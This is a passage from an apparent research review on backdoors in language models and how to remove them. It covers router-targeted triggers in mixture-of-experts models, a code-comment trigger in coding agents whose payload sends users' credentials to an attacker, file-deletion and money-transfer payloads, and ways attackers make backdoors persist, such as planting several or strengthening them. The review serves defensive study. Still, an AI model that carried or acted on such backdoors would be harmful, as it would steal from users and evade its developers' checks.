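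Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, pretrained models with several objectives on two data sets, of 3 million and 6 million examples. The stronger objectives, which produced models that were better at classifying images without task-specific training, were associated with backdoors that were harder to remove. The removal method CleanCLIP was ineffective with these objectives, even after extensive tuning of its settings.

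A possible explanation is that clean training changes a model less if the model is already good at what the training teaches. Ordinary retraining of the backdoored Llama 3 models may have failed for the same reason. If this explanation is right, a method that cleans Llama 2 7B might fail on a newer model of the same size. But Verma and colleagues found a correlation in one kind of model with one defence, and a particular objective could make removal hard for reasons unrelated to the model's capability.

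A backdoor that survives CleanCLIP may still be removable. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that existing cleaning methods failed against some simple visual triggers, while a new fine-tuning method removed the backdoors across several image encoders and types of attack, even when the clean pairs were synthetic.

### Backdoors in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have a router, which Pythia and Llama 2 lack and which an attacker can manipulate. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) ties the backdoor trigger to the path tokens take through the experts, and reports high attack success rates without damage to ordinary performance. *BadMoE* (2025) also designs its triggers around the router, and combines them with experts that the model underuses on the target task.

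Rarely used experts could be a problem for defenders who rely on fine-tuning. If none of the defender's clean tokens reach expert $i$, the output doesn't depend on that expert's weights $\theta_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = 0$$

where $L$ is the training loss. Fine-tuning would then leave the expert as it was, however long it went on. It could still change the router, so that triggered tokens go elsewhere, but ordinary text gives it little reason to. Planting a dummy backdoor might fail in the same way if the dummy's trigger leads to different experts than the attacker's.

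On the other hand, an expert that is inactive on ordinary text but active on a few odd strings would be an obvious place to look for a backdoor. A defender could list the least-used experts and delete them, probably with little loss in the model's performance. The two attack studies show only that such backdoors can exist, and experiments on dense models can't show whether these backdoors would be easier or harder to remove.

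### Agents after supervised and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested what happens to a backdoor when a developer trains somebody else's model into a software-engineering agent. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, first fine-tuned the model for 3,000 updates on successful examples of agents fixing software, then trained it for 150 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, each based on 100 triggered prompts.

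| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the backdoor rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 prompts the increase could easily be chance.

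Zhan and colleagues also let the attacker train the backdoored model further before handing it over. After the developer's training, the backdoor worked 22% of the time in the 3B model, 76% in the 7B model and 36% in the 30B model. Among variants of one model, the least firmly learned backdoors still worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the most firmly learned up to 95%. A removal rate measured on a backdoor that nobody tried to strengthen is therefore probably too optimistic.

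Whether survival after fine-tuning appears to rise with model size depends on how size is measured. The 30B model is a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters. Ordered by total parameters, the three models have survival rates of 8%, 20% and 7%. Ordered by active parameters, the two smaller models are at 7% and 8% and the largest is at 20%, which looks like a trend. Three models from two generations are too few to show which interpretation is right.

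None of the three models is a convincing stand-in for a frontier agent. The 3B and 7B models could not solve any of the 300 test tasks before the attack, so the test could not show whether planting the backdoor damaged them. The 30B model solved 101 tasks before the attack and 20 after, so its backdoor would have been easy to notice. The reinforcement learning also ran for only 150 steps, and a longer run might have a different effect.

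Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea of planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one in an agent built on Qwen3 8B. The attacker's triggers included a city in the user's profile, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Across 115 runs, planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase the attacker's in about 56% of cases. In 19 runs the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload instead, in 10 the backdoor partly survived, and in 15 it survived in full. (These 44 runs are 38% of 115, so the 56% seems to be a share of about 100 runs.)

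The 19 rerouted cases fit Lin and colleagues' idea that a backdoor planted by the defender can overwrite the attacker's. Huang and colleagues also found that the attacker's backdoor never survived in full when both triggers were of the same type, for example two cities. Training the defender's backdoor away then removed most of what remained of the attacker's. The attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model to carry on with the task, and in 14 of 18 when the model learned to mention the trigger and refuse.

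An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several. When a model had two to four, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only 36% of them. Training away one that the defender already knew about also removed 52 of 60 others. Huang and colleagues say they haven't tested other model sizes or mixture-of-experts models, and they describe their findings as tendencies.

Both studies started with a model that the attacker had fine-tuned. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead, and found that later training stages had little effect on the backdoor once it had appeared. In the 4B model, with a trigger made of ordinary text, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

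These figures are not comparable with Zhan and colleagues', because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

With $p = 0.08$, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 93%. The success rate per attempt could therefore be as low as 8%, although it would be higher if some prompts were much more susceptible than others. Counting a success in any of 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that meets the same trigger many times, but it makes a backdoor look stronger than a test with one attempt would.

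Attack success rose with model size in every configuration, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though confirming this would take more pretraining than they could run. A trillion-parameter model would be 250 times the size of their 4B model, while the models they tested span less than a sevenfold range. Still, their sequence of training stages was realistic, and all their evidence suggests that the backdoor would persist at larger sizes.

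### Newer models with backdoors built in

Researchers can now study models that are more modern than Pythia and also have open training data. The best example is the Gaperon family, which earlier chapters cited for evidence on where backdoors sit and how removal spreads. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and released the data, the code and hundreds of checkpoints. They put 25,600 poisoned samples for a French trigger and 25,600 for a German one into the pretraining data, with each sample appearing once. Each set is about a hundred times the size of the 250 samples in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

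| Gaperon model | French trigger works | German trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The rates rise with model size, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of size. The models were trained on different amounts of text, and the poisoned share of the training data was twice as large for the 24B model as for the 8B model.

The Swiss Apertus family has 8B and 70B models, and its developers also released the training code, checkpoints and scripts to rebuild the data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted a trigger meant to make the model answer in German, as well as false facts about Pokémon and strings for testing memorisation. The trigger appeared in only 50 conversations, each included twice. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so anyone testing a removal method on Apertus should first check that its backdoor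 works.

Apertus's training could also affect security tests, because its developers left 2% of tokens out of the training signal to stop the model from memorising text word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner finds triggers by getting a model to reproduce its poisoned samples, so it might do worse on Apertus than on a model with ordinary training. The two Apertus sizes also weren't trained on quite the same data, because the 8B model's training left out one stage of the 70B model's, so Pythia is still the better choice for a controlled comparison of sizes.

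Fully open families also let researchers check whether the questions in their utility tests appear in the training data. Godey and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and found exact copies of about 24% of the questions in MMLU, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Llama 2 7B scored 3.9 points higher on the copied questions than on the rest, though the copied questions may just be easier. If a mitigation lowers a model's MMLU score, part of the drop could come from forgetting memorized answers rather than losing ability. Godey and colleagues also released versions of Gaperon, named Garlic, that they deliberately trained on the test questions. A study that uses one of these versions should measure utility some other way.

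The backdoors planted in both families are harmless by design, which limits what they can show about harmful ones. Lasnier and colleagues found that Gaperon's triggers reuse the attention heads that handle French and German. They say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of a model in the same way. A model may have no components for stealing credentials that a backdoor could reuse as easily as those for writing French.

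### What small models are good for

The main argument for small test beds is that researchers can repeat experiments on them many times. Gaperon took 15 months and three computing grants of more than a million GPU-hours, and the Apertus developers used up to 4,096 GPUs. No one will repeat training on that scale 50 times to check a result. Souly and colleagues could train 72 models from scratch because the largest had only 13 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues could run 115 sequences of planting and removal because they used an 8B model.

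Repetition matters because single runs can be badly misleading. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, three runs of the 4B model had an average success rate of 10.5%, but one run had a rate of 20.0%. In their single runs with less poison, the success rate was 0.8% when poison made up 0.01% of the data and 1.4% with a twentieth as much poison. They attribute this difference to noise. A team that could afford only one run of a much larger model would be unable to detect this kind of error.

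Small models also let researchers find the cause of a result by changing one thing at a time. If a method fails on a frontier model, the developer may not know whether the cause is the model's size, the router, the reinforcement learning or how someone planted the backdoor.

The argument against relying on small models is that they lack some of the features that matter in frontier systems. Pythia can't refuse a harmful request, a 7B coding model that solves no tasks can't lose the ability to solve them, and a dense model has no router to attack. More experiments on these models won't fill those gaps. Relying on small test beds can also lead researchers to favour methods that work only on them, and the TrojAI programme, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge, tested no language model above seven billion parameters.

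It seems sensible to use small models to compare many methods and find causes, then test the few best methods on something much larger. For that to support a general claim, the small experiments have to vary the right things:

- To make a claim about size, a study needs several sizes from one family with the same training data and the same planting recipe. For mixture-of-experts models, it should vary the total and active parameters separately.
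- To make a claim about architecture, it needs several families at about the same size, and ideally two versions of one model that differ only in design.
- To make a claim about backdoors in general, it has to vary the trigger, the payload and the way the attacker plants the backdoor, including methods that edit the weights directly. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study along these lines.
- To make a claim about a removal method, it has to try several strengths of the method, measure whether the model behaves well again and not just whether a phrase is missing, and include a control, as Bouger and colleagues did.

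Testing every combination of three sizes, three families, three planting methods, three payloads and three random seeds would require $3^5 = 243$ backdoored models before anyone tried to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues avoided this by treating the trigger, the payload and the training method as separate parts that can be combined freely, then testing a random sample of the combinations. This can show which factors matter most on average, though it may miss effects that appear only in a particular combination.

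Researchers could also test their extrapolations directly by fitting a trend on models up to 13B, publishing the prediction for 70B, and then planting the same backdoor in the 70B Apertus model. Apertus is only about five times larger than the 13B models, and fine-tuning a backdoor into an existing model differs from pretraining with poisoned data. But if the trend fails at 70B, there is no reason to trust it at a trillion parameters.
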